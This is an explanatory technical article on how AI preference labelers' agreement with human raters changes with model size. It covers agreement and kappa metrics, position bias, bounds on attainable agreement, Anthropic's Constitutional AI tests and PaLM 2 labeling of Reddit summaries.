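# How AI labelers' agreement with human preferences changes with model size

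## What an agreement rate measures and how high it can go

An AI labeler, or judge, is a language model that reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better response, a job developers used to leave to human raters. Chatbot companies need tens of thousands of these choices to train new models and compare finished ones. A labeler can replace a person only to the extent that it makes the choices a person would make, so researchers measure how often the two agree. They have done this for models of very different sizes, where size means the number of parameters, the numerical values a model learns in training. Some of the best-known comparisons include models whose developers never published a parameter count, so their order by size is a guess, though usually a plausible one.

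*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes a typical item. A user asks what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, and asks for three examples of how that affects daily life. One chatbot repeats "increasing the money supply" three times in slightly different words. The other explains the effects on interest rates, inflation and jobs. A person reads both answers and picks one. The record of that choice is a preference label. Zheng and colleagues gave the same pair to GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, which chose the second answer and explained why.

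Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses preference labels to improve a chatbot in three steps. People compare responses. A separate reward model trains on those comparisons until it can score single responses in a way that reproduces the human rankings. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot toward responses with high scores. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) changed only the source of the comparisons, replacing people with PaLM 2, a family of Google language models. Lee and colleagues estimated that this cost less than a tenth as much as human annotation. However, a reward model that trains on a labeler's choices also picks up the labeler's mistakes. Lee and colleagues liken the process to distillation, in which one model learns to copy another.

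### From two probabilities to a percentage

Lee and colleagues end their prompt at the point where the labeler has to write "1" or "2", and read off the probability that the model gives to each. Suppose there are D pairs of responses. Write Pᵢ₁ and Pᵢ₂ for the two probabilities on pair i, and hᵢ for the number of the response that the human chose. Then

agreement rate = (1/D) · Σᵢ 1[ argmaxⱼ Pᵢⱼ = hᵢ ]

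The bracket with a 1 in front of it equals 1 when the labeler's more probable choice matches the human's, and 0 otherwise. The agreement rate is the mean of these ones and zeros. A labeler that guesses at random gets 50% on average.

The agreement rate doesn't measure a labeler's confidence. A labeler that assigns two responses probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 gets the same score as one that assigns them 0.99 and 0.01. Lee and colleagues trained their reward models on the full probabilities, so a labeler could become more useful for training if its probabilities reflected its uncertainty more accurately, even if its agreement rate did not change.

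The agreement rate also depends on whether the model is compared with one person or with a majority vote. Zheng and colleagues define agreement between two kinds of judge as the chance that a randomly drawn member of each makes the same choice on a randomly drawn question; if both kinds are human, the two must be different people. They give the example of three people who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs of voters agrees, so human-human agreement is 1/3. A model that picks A matches two of the three votes and scores 2/3, but against the majority vote it scores 100%. Published comparisons sometimes mix these references. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), which had people judge the persuasiveness of arguments, found that two people agreed on 56.0% of pairs while the AI judge matched the human majority on 72.0%. Both figures are sound, but they aren't directly comparable, because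 a majority vote cancels out most of the noise in individual judgments.

### Ties and chance

Many rating forms let people call a tie. With three possible answers, guessing produces 33% agreement instead of 50%, and agreement drops for everyone. Among the expert raters of Zheng and colleagues, human-human agreement on first answers was 63% with ties and 81% without, for the same people and answers. Dropping ties also cut the number of comparisons from 721 to 479, presumably by removing the hard ones. If two judges differ in how readily they declare a tie, the one that does so more often is then scored on easier comparisons. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising inside chatbot answers, found large differences of this kind among its judges, which shifted both raw and chance-corrected agreement.

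Chance correction usually means Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement that two raters would reach if each assigned labels at their usual frequencies without looking at the items. To get pₑ, the two raters' frequencies for each label are multiplied together and the products are added up. Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. It is most useful when one label dominates. Two native Persian speakers who checked chatbot answers about idioms for *FFE-Hallu* (2026) agreed on 91.5% of one model's answers, with a kappa of 0.84, and on 94.0% of another's, with a kappa of only 0.58. The formula implies that chance alone would have produced about 47% agreement on the first model and about 86% on the second.

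Kappa is simpler for pairwise preferences. If the order of the two responses is random, people choose "first" about half the time. This makes chance agreement, pₑ, one half, even for a judge that says "first" nine times out of ten (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5). Kappa then equals 2a − 1, where a is the agreement rate, so it adds no information beyond a. On the customary verbal scale for kappa, which *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reprints, 63% agreement (a kappa of 0.26) is "fair", 73% (0.46) is "moderate", and 81% (0.62) is barely "substantial".

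### Asking twice

Position bias, a judge's tendency to choose a response because of where it appears in the prompt, distorts agreement rates. Researchers correct for it with order swapping, in which they show the judge each pair twice, reversing the order the second time. They can combine the two answers in two ways, which can give different results.

Lee and colleagues average the judge's probabilities over the two presentation orders. If the judge gives response A a probability of 0.7 when A comes first and 0.4 when A comes second, the average is 0.55, so the label is A. Zheng and colleagues declare a winner only if the same response wins in both orders. Under their rule this pair is a tie, because the judge prefers A in the first order and B in the second. If the human chose A, the averaged label agrees with the human, while the tie either counts as a disagreement or is excluded from the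 agreement rate, depending on how ties are handled.

The way position bias is handled affects comparisons across model sizes, because Lee and colleagues found the bias to be worst in their smallest labeler. Suppose a small labeler gives 0.90 to whichever response comes first. Averaging over both orders leaves it near 0.5 on almost every pair, so its label depends on a difference of a percentage point or two and its agreement rate will be low. The tie rule turns almost all of its verdicts into ties. If those are dropped, the only pairs left are the few where one response was so much better that the labeler preferred it in both orders, and its agreement rate on those may be very high.

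### The highest attainable agreement

A labeler that always picked the response most raters prefer would still disagree with some preference labels, because some labels record the choice of a person in the minority. Its agreement rate would be the highest attainable. Human-human agreement, which takes only two votes per pair to measure, is enough to bound this rate.

Take a single pair of responses. Let q be the share of raters who prefer the more popular response, so that q lies between 1/2 and 1, and let u = 2q − 1. This u measures how lopsided opinion is: 0 for an even split, 1 for unanimity. Two raters drawn at random agree if both choose the popular response or both choose the other one, which happens with probability q² + (1 − q)², and that works out to (1 + u²)/2. The perfect labeler agrees with one randomly drawn vote with probability q, which is (1 + u)/2. Now average over all the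 pairs in the dataset, writing E for the average:

human-human agreement: a = (1 + E[u²])/2

highest attainable agreement: c = (1 + E[u])/2

Since u is never above 1, u² is never above u, and so a cannot exceed c. In the other direction, the average of a set of numbers never exceeds the square root of the average of their squares, so E[u] is at most √E[u²]. The first equation says that E[u²] is 2a − 1. Put together:

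a ≤ c ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1))/2

The quantity under the root is the kappa of two human raters. The table gives the range for three rates that recur in the literature. The figure quoted for Anthropic's dialogue data is 63%, labelers of Reddit summaries reach about 73%, and the no-ties rate of the experts above is 81%.

| Human-human agreement | Kappa | Range for the highest attainable agreement |
|---|---|---|
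| 63% | 0.26 | 63% to 75% |
| 73% | 0.46 | 73% to 84% |
| 81% | 0.62 | 81% to 89% |

For a given rate of agreement between human raters, the highest rate a labeler can reach depends on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. A human rate of 73% could come from a dataset in which raters are unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the other 54%. A perfect labeler then matches every vote in the first group and, whichever side it picks, half the votes in the second, so it can't exceed the human rate (46 + 27 = 73%). The same 73% could also come from a dataset in which every pair splits raters 84% to 16%. Two raters then agree about 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²), but a labeler that always picks the majority side matches 84% of votes. Real datasets fall somewhere between these two cases, and the agreement rate alone doesn't show which is closer.

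The gap widens if the reference is a majority vote. Under equal noise, using the majority of three raters raises the perfect labeler's score from 84% to about 93%, because the majority picks the popular response more often than a single rater does. In the dataset of unanimous and evenly split pairs, the score stays at 73% however many people vote, because the majority on an evenly split pair is equally likely to favor either response.

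The derivation assumes that there are no ties, that raters come from one pool and vote independently, and that the labeler has no information about who is voting. A model that could identify a particular rater and had learned that rater's preferences could have an agreement rate above c.

Estimating c directly from more votes per pair, instead of bounding it, gives too high a figure when panels are small. With three raters, one side always has at least two votes, so even on a pair where opinion is exactly divided, the larger side holds 75% of the votes on average, though no labeler could do better than 50%. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) treats the same problem for another measure of disagreement, the entropy of the labels. Zheng and colleagues use the agreement between a single human and the human majority as their upper limit and get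 90% on first answers without ties, slightly above the 89% that the inequality permits at a human-human rate of 81%. The two figures rest on somewhat different sets of votes, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but the 90% is probably too high because each vote helps form the majority it is compared with.

Leaving that vote out gives held-out annotator agreement, which is how often one person sides with the majority of the others. This errs on the low side, because the majority of a few people is sometimes wrong about the popular choice. Under the same assumptions, it always falls between a and c. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset in which panels of five compare AI-generated graphic designs, reports held-out agreement of 74.1% and a second limit of 76.7%. The second limit is the accuracy of a model that is always right when the panel splits 5–0 or 4–1 and guesses when it splits 3–2. The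 76.7% figure implies that 3–2 splits made up about 47% of the pairs. *TASTE* therefore recommends treating any accuracy above 78% on its data as a probable sign of leaked test answers.

### Why beating human-human agreement is a low bar

Any rate between a and c is higher than the rate at which people agree with each other, and a labeler can reach it without any insight that the raters lack. In the equal-noise dataset above, an ordinary rater sides with the majority on 84% of pairs, so a judge exceeds the 73% rate of human-human agreement if it is more typical than that and sides with the majority more often. This is possible because a comparison between two people includes noise from both of them, while a steady judge adds no noise to its comparison with a person.

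Studies often find that a language model agrees with human raters more than the raters agree with each other. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts who annotated records of AI research agents agreed with each other 92.6% of the time, and a language model agreed with them 95.7% of the time. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) found several models slightly above a human-human kappa of 0.801. It suggested that these models may filter out individual people's mistakes, or that they may flatten legitimate disagreements by following the majority where a minority had a point. Agreement rates cannot distinguish between these explanations. *ACORN* (2024) replaced one randomly chosen rater with a model, and interpreted a rise in the panel's agreement as a sign that the model both agrees with people and is biased toward the majority.

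A fairer comparison gives the person and the judge the same reference. *HREF* (2024) collected four human preferences for each pair of responses and scored both people and judges by leave-one-out agreement. People reached 67.0%, and the best version of a GPT-4 Turbo judge, whose parameter count OpenAI has not published, reached 67.4%. The difference is negligible for practical purposes, but comparing the judge's score with pairwise human agreement would probably have shown the judge ahead. *LEXam* (2025) uses a similar method for law exams, with scores instead of choices. It sets aside one of three experts and tests whether the judge or that expert comes closer to the average of the other two.

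Agreement rates are also hard to compare across datasets. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) replicated 14 text-annotation studies and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa. In the seven studies where human coders agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven, the human average was 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. A drop of that size between two preference datasets could easily be mistaken for a weakness in the labeler when the cause was lower agreement among the people.

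### Two human baselines

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, reports one of the most cited human agreement rates. About 40 contractors who had passed a screening test labeled the training data, and they agreed with one another 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points). A second group from the same vendors took no screening test and produced no training data. OpenAI calls them "held-out labelers", a term unrelated to held-out annotator agreement. They agreed with one another 77.3% of the time (±1.3 points), and the paper doesn't explain why the unscreened group was more consistent. By the inequality, the highest attainable agreement is between 73% and 84% for the first group and between 77% and 87% for the second.

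OpenAI's reward models predicted the choices of labelers they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of new labelers with 69.6%. The first figure nearly matches the human-human agreement rate of 72.6%, but it could still rise by more than 11 points if the limit is as high as 84%.

The human agreement rate also depends on how the question is worded. *Safe RLHF* (2023) compared crowdworkers who gave one overall preference with others who judged helpfulness and safety separately. Agreement was 61.65% on overall preference, 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Presumably, people can agree on which answer is more helpful and which is safer but still weigh the two differently. The upper bound on c rises from 74% for overall preference to 81% for helpfulness, even if the model stays the same.

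Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless dialogue needs more careful interpretation. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two responses at each turn and picked the more helpful one, or the more harmful one when they were trying to provoke bad behavior. Anthropic recorded how strong each preference was, discarded the weakest ones and kept no ties. It did not select workers by how often they agreed with anyone else. When it checked agreement afterwards, it found "poor average agreement (about 63%)".

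The 63% figure compares Anthropic's researchers with the crowdworkers, so it isn't human-human agreement in the sense used here, though it is often read that way. The two groups may want different things from a chatbot. The lower bound of 63% still holds, because a labeler that always took the crowdworkers' popular choice would match their votes at least as often as the researchers do. The upper bound of 75% holds only if the two groups have the same tastes. Otherwise, the crowdworkers could in principle be nearly unanimous among themselves while the researchers disagreed with them, and a labeler could then match far more than 75% of the crowdworkers' votes.

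The sample is also small, about 320 comparisons. Anthropic suspected it was a bad sample because its preference models (Anthropic's name for reward models) scored several points lower on it than on the full test set. Even so, the largest of these models agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although it had learned only from crowdworkers' choices.

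## Anthropic's language models of up to 52 billion parameters

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) published an early plot of AI labelers' accuracy against their actual parameter counts. They wanted to stop paying people to compare harmful responses. Instead, they planned to give a language model a short list of written principles (the "constitution") and have it pick the less harmful response. To test whether this could work, they ran models of increasing size on 438 comparisons for which they had already decided the better response. Larger models agreed with those decisions more often, and the largest came close to the accuracy of a preference model trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

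### Where the comparisons came from

About half of the 438 items come from a paper published a year earlier, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). The researchers wrote 221 comparisons, about fifty each for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the rest labeled "other". Each comparison is a conversation with two possible replies at the end, which the researchers ranked themselves.

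Anthropic ran the items on seven models with 13 million, 42 million, 197 million, 810 million, 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. All seven shared one design and trained on the same 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so size was almost the only thing that varied. This comparison therefore isolates the effect of size better than any between models from different companies, but its results are specific to this family of models. The 52-billion model saw fewer than eight tokens per parameter, and a model of the same size with longer training might do considerably better.

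Askell and colleagues did not ask the models which reply was better. They measured how much more probable a reply a became once the model had seen the question q:

I(a, q) = log [ P(a | q) / P(a) ]

A long reply has a low probability because each word multiplies in another factor below one. Dividing by P(a), the probability of the reply without the question, removes much of this penalty. The model's "choice" is the reply with the higher score. This score measures the model's tendency to write a reply, which isn't quite the same as judging it.

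Larger models did somewhat better even with no special prompt. When the researchers put a 4,600-word text of 14 invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant before each item, accuracy rose, and it increased faster with model size. Two of the researchers wrote those conversations before any test items existed and later helped write the items, so some of the gain may come from a shared idea of what a good assistant sounds like. Askell and colleagues also did not try to separate good conduct from general ability, so a larger model could score higher just by knowing more facts.

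### Reading a choice from probabilities

Bai and colleagues reported that by the end of 2022, models could get well over 90% of the 221 old items right, which left little room for larger models to do better. They therefore wrote 217 harder comparisons, mostly subtle tests of harmlessness. In some, the worse reply is evasive and the better reply engages with the question without doing harm.

Accuracy on all 438 items depends on this mix of easy and hard items. A model that got 93% of the old items and 70% of the new ones would score about 82% overall, but a different mix would give it a different score. The level of the curve therefore means little outside this test, though its slope is more informative.

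This time the models answered a multiple-choice question. The prompt contains the conversation, an instruction such as to choose the less harmful response, the two replies marked (A) and (B), and the words "The answer is:". As Lee and colleagues later did with "1" and "2", the researchers read off the log probabilities of the two options, ℓA and ℓB. They then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one:

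p(A) = exp(ℓA) / ( exp(ℓA) + exp(ℓB) )

If the model gives (A) a probability of 0.41 and (B) a probability of 0.20, with the remaining 0.39 spread over other continuations, the rescaled probability p(A) is 0.41/0.61, or about 0.67, and the label is A. The method works on a pretrained model, which has only learned to predict text and hasn't been trained further as a chatbot. On the 438 items, the 52-billion-parameter model's rescaled probabilities were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that replies it gave about 70% were the better ones roughly 70% of the time.

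### What step-by-step reasoning added

In the second version of the test, the model wrote out its reasoning before choosing between the two replies, a technique called chain-of-thought. The prompt ended with "Let's think step-by-step". This improved accuracy significantly for the larger models and less for the small ones, so accuracy rose more steeply with model size.

Chain-of-thought removes most of the information about uncertainty from the labels, because a model that has just written a paragraph in favor of reply A gives A a probability close to 1. For the test, Bai and colleagues sampled five chains of reasoning for each item and averaged the five probabilities, which raised accuracy a little further. If the five runs gave A probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.03, 0.95 and 0.02, the average would be 0.59, which still favors A but reflects the disagreement between runs.

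When Anthropic trained a chatbot on the labels, it limited every probability to between 40% and 60%, so 99% became 60%. Models trained on the limited labels behaved better and gave less extreme responses. A plot of agreement against model size doesn't show this benefit, because agreement depends only on which reply the labeler prefers, and the limits don't change that.

To produce training labels, Bai and colleagues took the reasoning from a chatbot already trained on human judgments of helpfulness, because it wrote better arguments than a pretrained model. If they also used such a chatbot in the test, some of the reasoning labeler's gain over the plain one came from that earlier training, and the labeler was not entirely free of human preference data.

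### The forecast for larger models

The preference model in the comparison got an item right if it gave the better reply the higher score. It was trained on human labels, while the labelers had only a prompt. Bai and colleagues concluded from the shape of the curves that models larger than 52 billion parameters "will be competitive with human feedback-trained preference models".

The forecast was reasonable, but it rested on thin evidence. Bai and colleagues plotted the accuracies without giving the values in the text, so readers have to judge the remaining gap by eye. The model family had seven sizes at most, each about four times the last. Reasoning helped mainly the larger models, so the part of the curve that the forecast extends probably depends on the two or three largest. With 438 items, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of almost 4 points in either direction. Comparing two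 models on the same items reduces this noise somewhat, but a gap of a few points between two curves would still be hard to distinguish from no gap.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* found that the accuracy of preference models also rises with size, roughly linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count. A labeler of 200 billion parameters might therefore match a preference model of 52 billion but be less accurate than one of its own size. The forecast doesn't specify which of these comparisons applies.

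On the other hand, the preference model was probably at a disadvantage on the new items, because its labels came from a period when Anthropic's instructions led crowdworkers to favor evasive replies. Bai and colleagues thought their preference models had probably learned to reward evasiveness as a result. Some of the 217 new items count the evasive reply as wrong, so on those items the human labels would have trained the preference model to prefer the wrong answer. A prompted labeler did not have this bias. Part of the prompted labeler's success in closing the gap may therefore reflect a change in what Anthropic wanted from its chatbot between collecting the labels and writing the test.

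Later work by Lee and colleagues provides less direct evidence about the forecast. Agreement also rose with size across their three PaLM 2 labelers, but the study used summaries instead of conversations, and Google has not published the models' parameter counts.

### Whose answers count as correct

Anthropic's researchers wrote the 438 items and chose the "correct" answer to each. The items don't come with votes from many raters, so they can't be used to calculate human-human agreement or to estimate the highest attainable agreement in the way described earlier. In principle the limit is close to 100%, because the researchers wrote each pair so that one reply would be better. Only mistakes in the answer key and items on which reasonable people differ would lower it.

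People outside the company agreed with the key much less often. The paper on PaLM, an earlier Google language model, reported a mean human score of 75% on the original items. A labeler that matched the key perfectly would therefore score 100% on the test but agree with a randomly chosen person from that group only 75% of the time.

Anthropic's preference model scored 86% on the same items in April 2022, or about 190 of the 221. Although it learned from crowdworkers, it agreed with the researchers more often than the average person did, as a consistent model can when individual raters are noisy. In each of its three most confident errors, it preferred a thorough, sophisticated-sounding but misleading answer to a reply that admitted ignorance.

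Those errors point to a weakness that Askell and colleagues recognized in their honesty items. Whether a reply is honest depends on what the assistant knows, so "I'm not sure" may be honest from a weak model but false from one that knows the answer. The answer key has one correct reply for each item regardless of the assistant's ability, so it may fit stronger assistants less well than the ones it was written for.

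Agreement depends at least as much on the items as on the judges. When the same researchers compared about 320 ordinary pairs of chatbot responses, the comparisons behind the 63% figure, the preference model agreed with them only slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. On the items the researchers wrote themselves, it agreed with them 86% of the time. Anthropic's researchers were the reference in both cases, so most of the difference must come from the pairs. Two responses from a chatbot are often about equally good, while a test author writes one good reply and one flawed one. Ordinary pairs are the more relevant test for a developer who plans to replace human raters, and accuracy on the 438 items probably overstates how well a labeler would do on ordinary pairs.

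Crowdworkers' preferences are also an imperfect standard for judging AI labelers. Askell and colleagues had contractors chat with models of different sizes and pick the better response at each turn, for about 6,000 comparisons in all. The models' ratings rose steadily with the logarithm of size from 197 million to 13 billion parameters and then barely changed, and contractors preferred the 52-billion model to the 13-billion one only 55% of the time. The researchers did not believe that the two models were equally capable, and blamed the contractors' brief instructions and incentive to finish quickly. If they were right, AI labelers' agreement with such raters could stop rising with model size even while the labelers kept improving, because the raters would miss differences that better labelers detect.

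*RLCD* (2023) shows how much the two kinds of reference can differ. It tested preference models, including some trained on an AI labeler's choices, on 2,000 human-labeled examples from Anthropic's dialogue data. On harmlessness, the models trained on AI labels, including the 30B version, scored below chance. This means they had learned a preference opposed to the crowdworkers', possibly because the crowdworkers favored evasive replies. The test measures the labeler only indirectly, since the preference model can add its own errors. Even so, *RLCD* found that the 30B version worked reasonably well for making a chatbot less harmful.

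## PaLM 2 in three sizes as a labeler of summaries

Anthropic used comparisons written as a test, but Lee and colleagues used pairs of short summaries that paid raters had already judged for OpenAI. They ran three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 on these pairs. The smallest, XS, agreed with the raters on 62.7% of pairs, S on 73.8% and L on 78.0%. Position bias probably explains most of the gap between XS and L. L's rate also looks less impressive compared with a human agreement rate for similar pairs than with the human rate that Lee and colleagues quote.

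### The raters and their pairs

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected the comparisons in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* to train a model to summarize Reddit posts. Each comparison has a post, a pair of one- or two-sentence summaries, and a rater's choice between them. About two thirds of the posts are about relationships.

The raters first read the summaries and wrote down what each seemed to mean. They then read the post and marked their preference on a nine-point scale, from certainty that one summary was better to certainty that the other was. The researchers trained the raters, discussed disagreements with them and dismissed the weakest. Most pairs received only one vote, so an AI labeler's agreement rate on this dataset mostly measures how often it matches one person's choice, even when that person made a mistake.

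### How PaLM 2 labels a pair

The prompt opens with a preamble, which Lee and colleagues wrote in two versions. The "Base" version tells the model that it is an expert rater and asks which summary is better. The "Detailed" version defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, closely following the wording of a rubric OpenAI had given its own raters. Some prompts then add solved examples. The post and the two summaries come next, and the prompt ends with "Preferred Summary=" so that the model's next token should be 1 or 2.

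The prompt that worked best on summaries has no solved examples and adds a reasoning step. It first asks the model to explain which summary is better on the four criteria, and the model writes a rationale averaging 61 tokens. Lee and colleagues then append this rationale and "Preferred Summary=" to the original prompt and take the rescaled probabilities of "1" and "2", as Anthropic had done with (A) and (B).

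The model's rationale can be wrong even when its choice is defensible. In one post, someone feared that their girlfriend, who had not yet started college, would fall for someone else. The first summary attributed the poster's insecurity to a "lack of college graduation". The model chose the other summary and mistakenly wrote in its rationale that the first claimed the girlfriend had graduated, but the preference label records only the choice.

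Finally, the model repeats both steps with the summaries in reverse order, and Lee and colleagues take the label from the averaged probabilities.

### Agreement by size

| Model | Agreement with raters | Same position chosen in both orders | Position favored on those pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 XS | 62.7% | 56% | second (99%) |
| PaLM 2 S | 73.8% | 21% | second (91%) |
| PaLM 2 L | 78.0% | 18% | first (94%) |

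Lee and colleagues computed agreement on a random sample of 3,000 to 4,000 pairs for each task. With samples that large, each rate has a margin of error of less than 2 points, so the change in agreement at either step between model sizes is unlikely to be due to chance.

The shape of the curve is unknown, because nobody outside Google knows how far apart the three models are in size. Google has not disclosed PaLM 2's parameter count, as *A Reality check of the benefits of LLM in business* (2024) notes. Google's *Introducing PaLM 2* lists four sizes, which from smallest to largest are Gecko, Otter, Bison and Unicorn, while Lee and colleagues write XS, S and L. Computing's *Google's new AI training data fivefold larger than predecessors* repeated a CNBC report that PaLM 2 had 340 billion parameters, but the figure was not tied to a particular size, and Google declined to comment to CNBC.

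Without parameter counts for the three PaLM 2 sizes, their agreement rates don't show whether agreement levels off as models grow. If each step multiplied the parameters by the same factor, agreement was starting to level off, because the gain shrank from 11.1 points to 4.2. If S had eight times as many parameters as XS but L only twice as many as S, the gain was 3.7 points per doubling on the first step and 4.2 on the second, with no leveling off. Stiennon and colleagues knew the sizes of their seven reward models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, and could report a slope of about 1.8 points of accuracy per doubling.

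Lee and colleagues compared labeler sizes only on summaries, so the result may not carry over to dialogue or longer answers. They also seem to have given all three models the prompt that suited L best. In Anthropic's test, reasoning helped large models much more than small ones. A prompt chosen for XS might have raised its agreement rate somewhat, which would make the effect of size smaller than it appears in the table.

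### What the human figure of 73% to 77% compares

Lee and colleagues compare L's 78% with a human agreement rate of 73% to 77%, which they attribute to the OpenAI dataset, and conclude that L does well in absolute terms. On one subset of that data, hired raters agreed with OpenAI's researchers 77% of the time (with a standard error of 2 points), and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (with a standard error of 4). Neither figure measures how often two hired raters agreed with each other, although L was trying to match hired raters' votes. Stiennon and colleagues put that rate at 72% across the training data.

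The subset is also peculiar. A single 1.3-billion-parameter model wrote both summaries in every pair, and Stiennon and colleagues chose these pairs because they had labeled more of them than of any other kind. On pairs from this model, two hired raters agreed with each other only 68.6% of the time. It is strange that raters matched the researchers more often than either group matched itself. If all three rates came from the same pairs, with independent votes, agreement between the groups could not exceed

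(1 + √((2 · 0.73 − 1)(2 · 0.686 − 1)))/2 ≈ 71%

The observed 77% is well above this, so the three rates were probably measured on different pairs, or sampling error has shifted some of them a lot. Either way, the range is a rough standard for judging a labeler.

Two summaries written by the same model are often close in quality, but not all the pairs that PaLM 2 L labeled came from a single model. The full dataset also includes pairs that compare a model's summary with the Reddit poster's own. Stiennon and colleagues report that agreement between raters and researchers ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient raters on the hardest pairs, to about 85%, for the most proficient raters on the easiest.

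The pairs in L's test were probably easier still, because Lee and colleagues kept only summary pairs that the rater had marked 1, 2, 8 or 9 on the nine-point scale. They did not apply this filter to dialogue. The filter favors the labeler by removing pairs in which the summaries are about equally good and votes that the rater half guessed. Stiennon and colleagues give an example of a hard comparison, in which the post is about a bride without a mother who dreads shopping for a dress. One summary gets a detail wrong, and the other is accurate but misses the point of the post. Four raters chose the first and three chose the second, so no labeler could match more than four of the seven votes. Raters are presumably less sure about such a pair, and many of the votes on it would fail the filter.

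For their own filtering, Stiennon and colleagues set a confidence threshold for each rater, at the level where they expected the remaining votes to agree with the researchers' choices 80% of the time. This is the closest available human figure for confident votes, and L's 78% is slightly below it. The comparison is imperfect because the 80% was a target and the thresholds differed between raters, while Lee and colleagues applied the same cutoffs to everyone. Still, if filtering raises the human rate from the low 70s to about 80%, L's apparent lead disappears.

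Agreement may be able to exceed 80%. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority vote of three raters, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. That is close to the 78% expected if every pair divided raters in the same proportion, so if raters and researchers share the same tastes, most of the disagreement seems to be individual error. A labeler without such error could probably agree with single human votes on close to 83% of unfiltered pairs, the highest rate possible when humans agree 72% of the time, and on a larger share of filtered pairs.

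### How much of the gap is position bias

Lee and colleagues measured position bias as the share of pairs on which a labeler chose the same position in both orders, and therefore a different summary each time. A labeler that picked positions at random would do this on half of all pairs. XS did it on 56%, S on 21% and L on 18%. XS chose the second position in 99% of those cases, so its choices weren't random. S also leaned toward the second position and L toward the first, so a correction that helped one size could make another worse.

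A rough calculation separates this bias from the ability to tell a good summary from a bad one. Let s be the share of pairs on which the labeler chose by position, and suppose that the averaged label is no better than a coin flip on them. If x is the agreement rate on the other pairs, the overall rate is

A = 0.5 · s + x · (1 − s), which gives x = (A − 0.5 · s)/(1 − s)

XS agreed with human preferences on about 79% of the pairs where it was consistent, calculated as (0.627 − 0.28)/0.44. The same calculation gives 80% for S and 84% for L. The gap between the smallest and largest models shrinks from 15 points on all pairs to 5 on the pairs where each was consistent.

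Under this assumption, XS would have reached about 74% overall if it had chosen by position only as often as L did, which closes 11 of the 15 points between them. The same adjustment removes almost all of the gap between XS and S, so S did better mostly because it was more consistent. The difference in position bias between S and L was small and explains about 1 of the 4 points between them, so L's advantage over S came mostly from better judgment.

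Much here depends on the coin-flip assumption, which may underrate small labelers. Suppose one position adds a fixed amount b to the log-odds of whichever summary is there, and the content of the summaries adds d in favor of summary A. Then A's probability is σ(d + b) in the favored position and σ(d − b) in the other, where σ converts log-odds to a probability. The average of the two is above 0.5 exactly when d is positive, however large b is. With d = 0.5 and b = 2, the probabilities are 0.92 and 0.18, and their average, 0.55, still picks A. Under this model, averaging completely removes the effect of position bias on which summary is picked, so the labels on these pairs are informative.

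Averaging over both orders is less likely to recover a preference when the model reasons first, because a model that has just written an argument for one summary gives it a probability close to 1. If it argues for A in one order and for B in the other, the two results average to about one half. Lee and colleagues measured the bias with reasoning switched on, so it is plausible but unconfirmed that the labels in these cases were effectively random. The table shows how much the results depend on that assumption.

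| Model | Agreement on consistent pairs if 50% of the others are right | Agreement on consistent pairs if 60% of the others are right |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 XS | 79% | 66% |
| PaLM 2 S | 80% | 77% |
| PaLM 2 L | 84% | 82% |

If the labels on position-driven pairs were right 60% of the time, XS would be far behind on the consistent pairs too, and position bias would explain much less of the gap. We could tell which column is closer to the truth from separate agreement rates for the consistent and inconsistent pairs, but not from a single rate per model.

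The pairs on which a model is consistent may also be easier to label. XS was consistent on only 44% of the sample, probably the pairs in which one summary was plainly better, while L was consistent on 82%. XS's 79% and L's 84% therefore come from different sets of pairs, and XS would probably score below 79% on L's set. That would make the estimate of 74% for a less biased XS too high.

Lee and colleagues suggest that larger models judge the content of the summaries more faithfully because they are more capable. On that view, a small model falls back on position when it can't tell the summaries apart, so its position bias is partly a symptom of weak judgment. Removing the bias, for example by training the model to ignore order, would then not recover all 11 points.

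### Prompts compared with size

Lee and colleagues tried eleven prompts on PaLM 2 L. The table gives agreement rates for eight of them. Its two right-hand columns cover Anthropic's dialogue data, where the labeler picks the more helpful or the less harmful response.

| Prompt for PaLM 2 L | Summaries | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Base, two examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
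| Base, with reasoning | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, one example | 76.2% | 67.6% | 71.5% |
| Detailed, two examples | 76.3% | 67.3% | 71.6% |
| Detailed, eight examples | 69.8% | not tested | not tested |
| Detailed, with reasoning | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |

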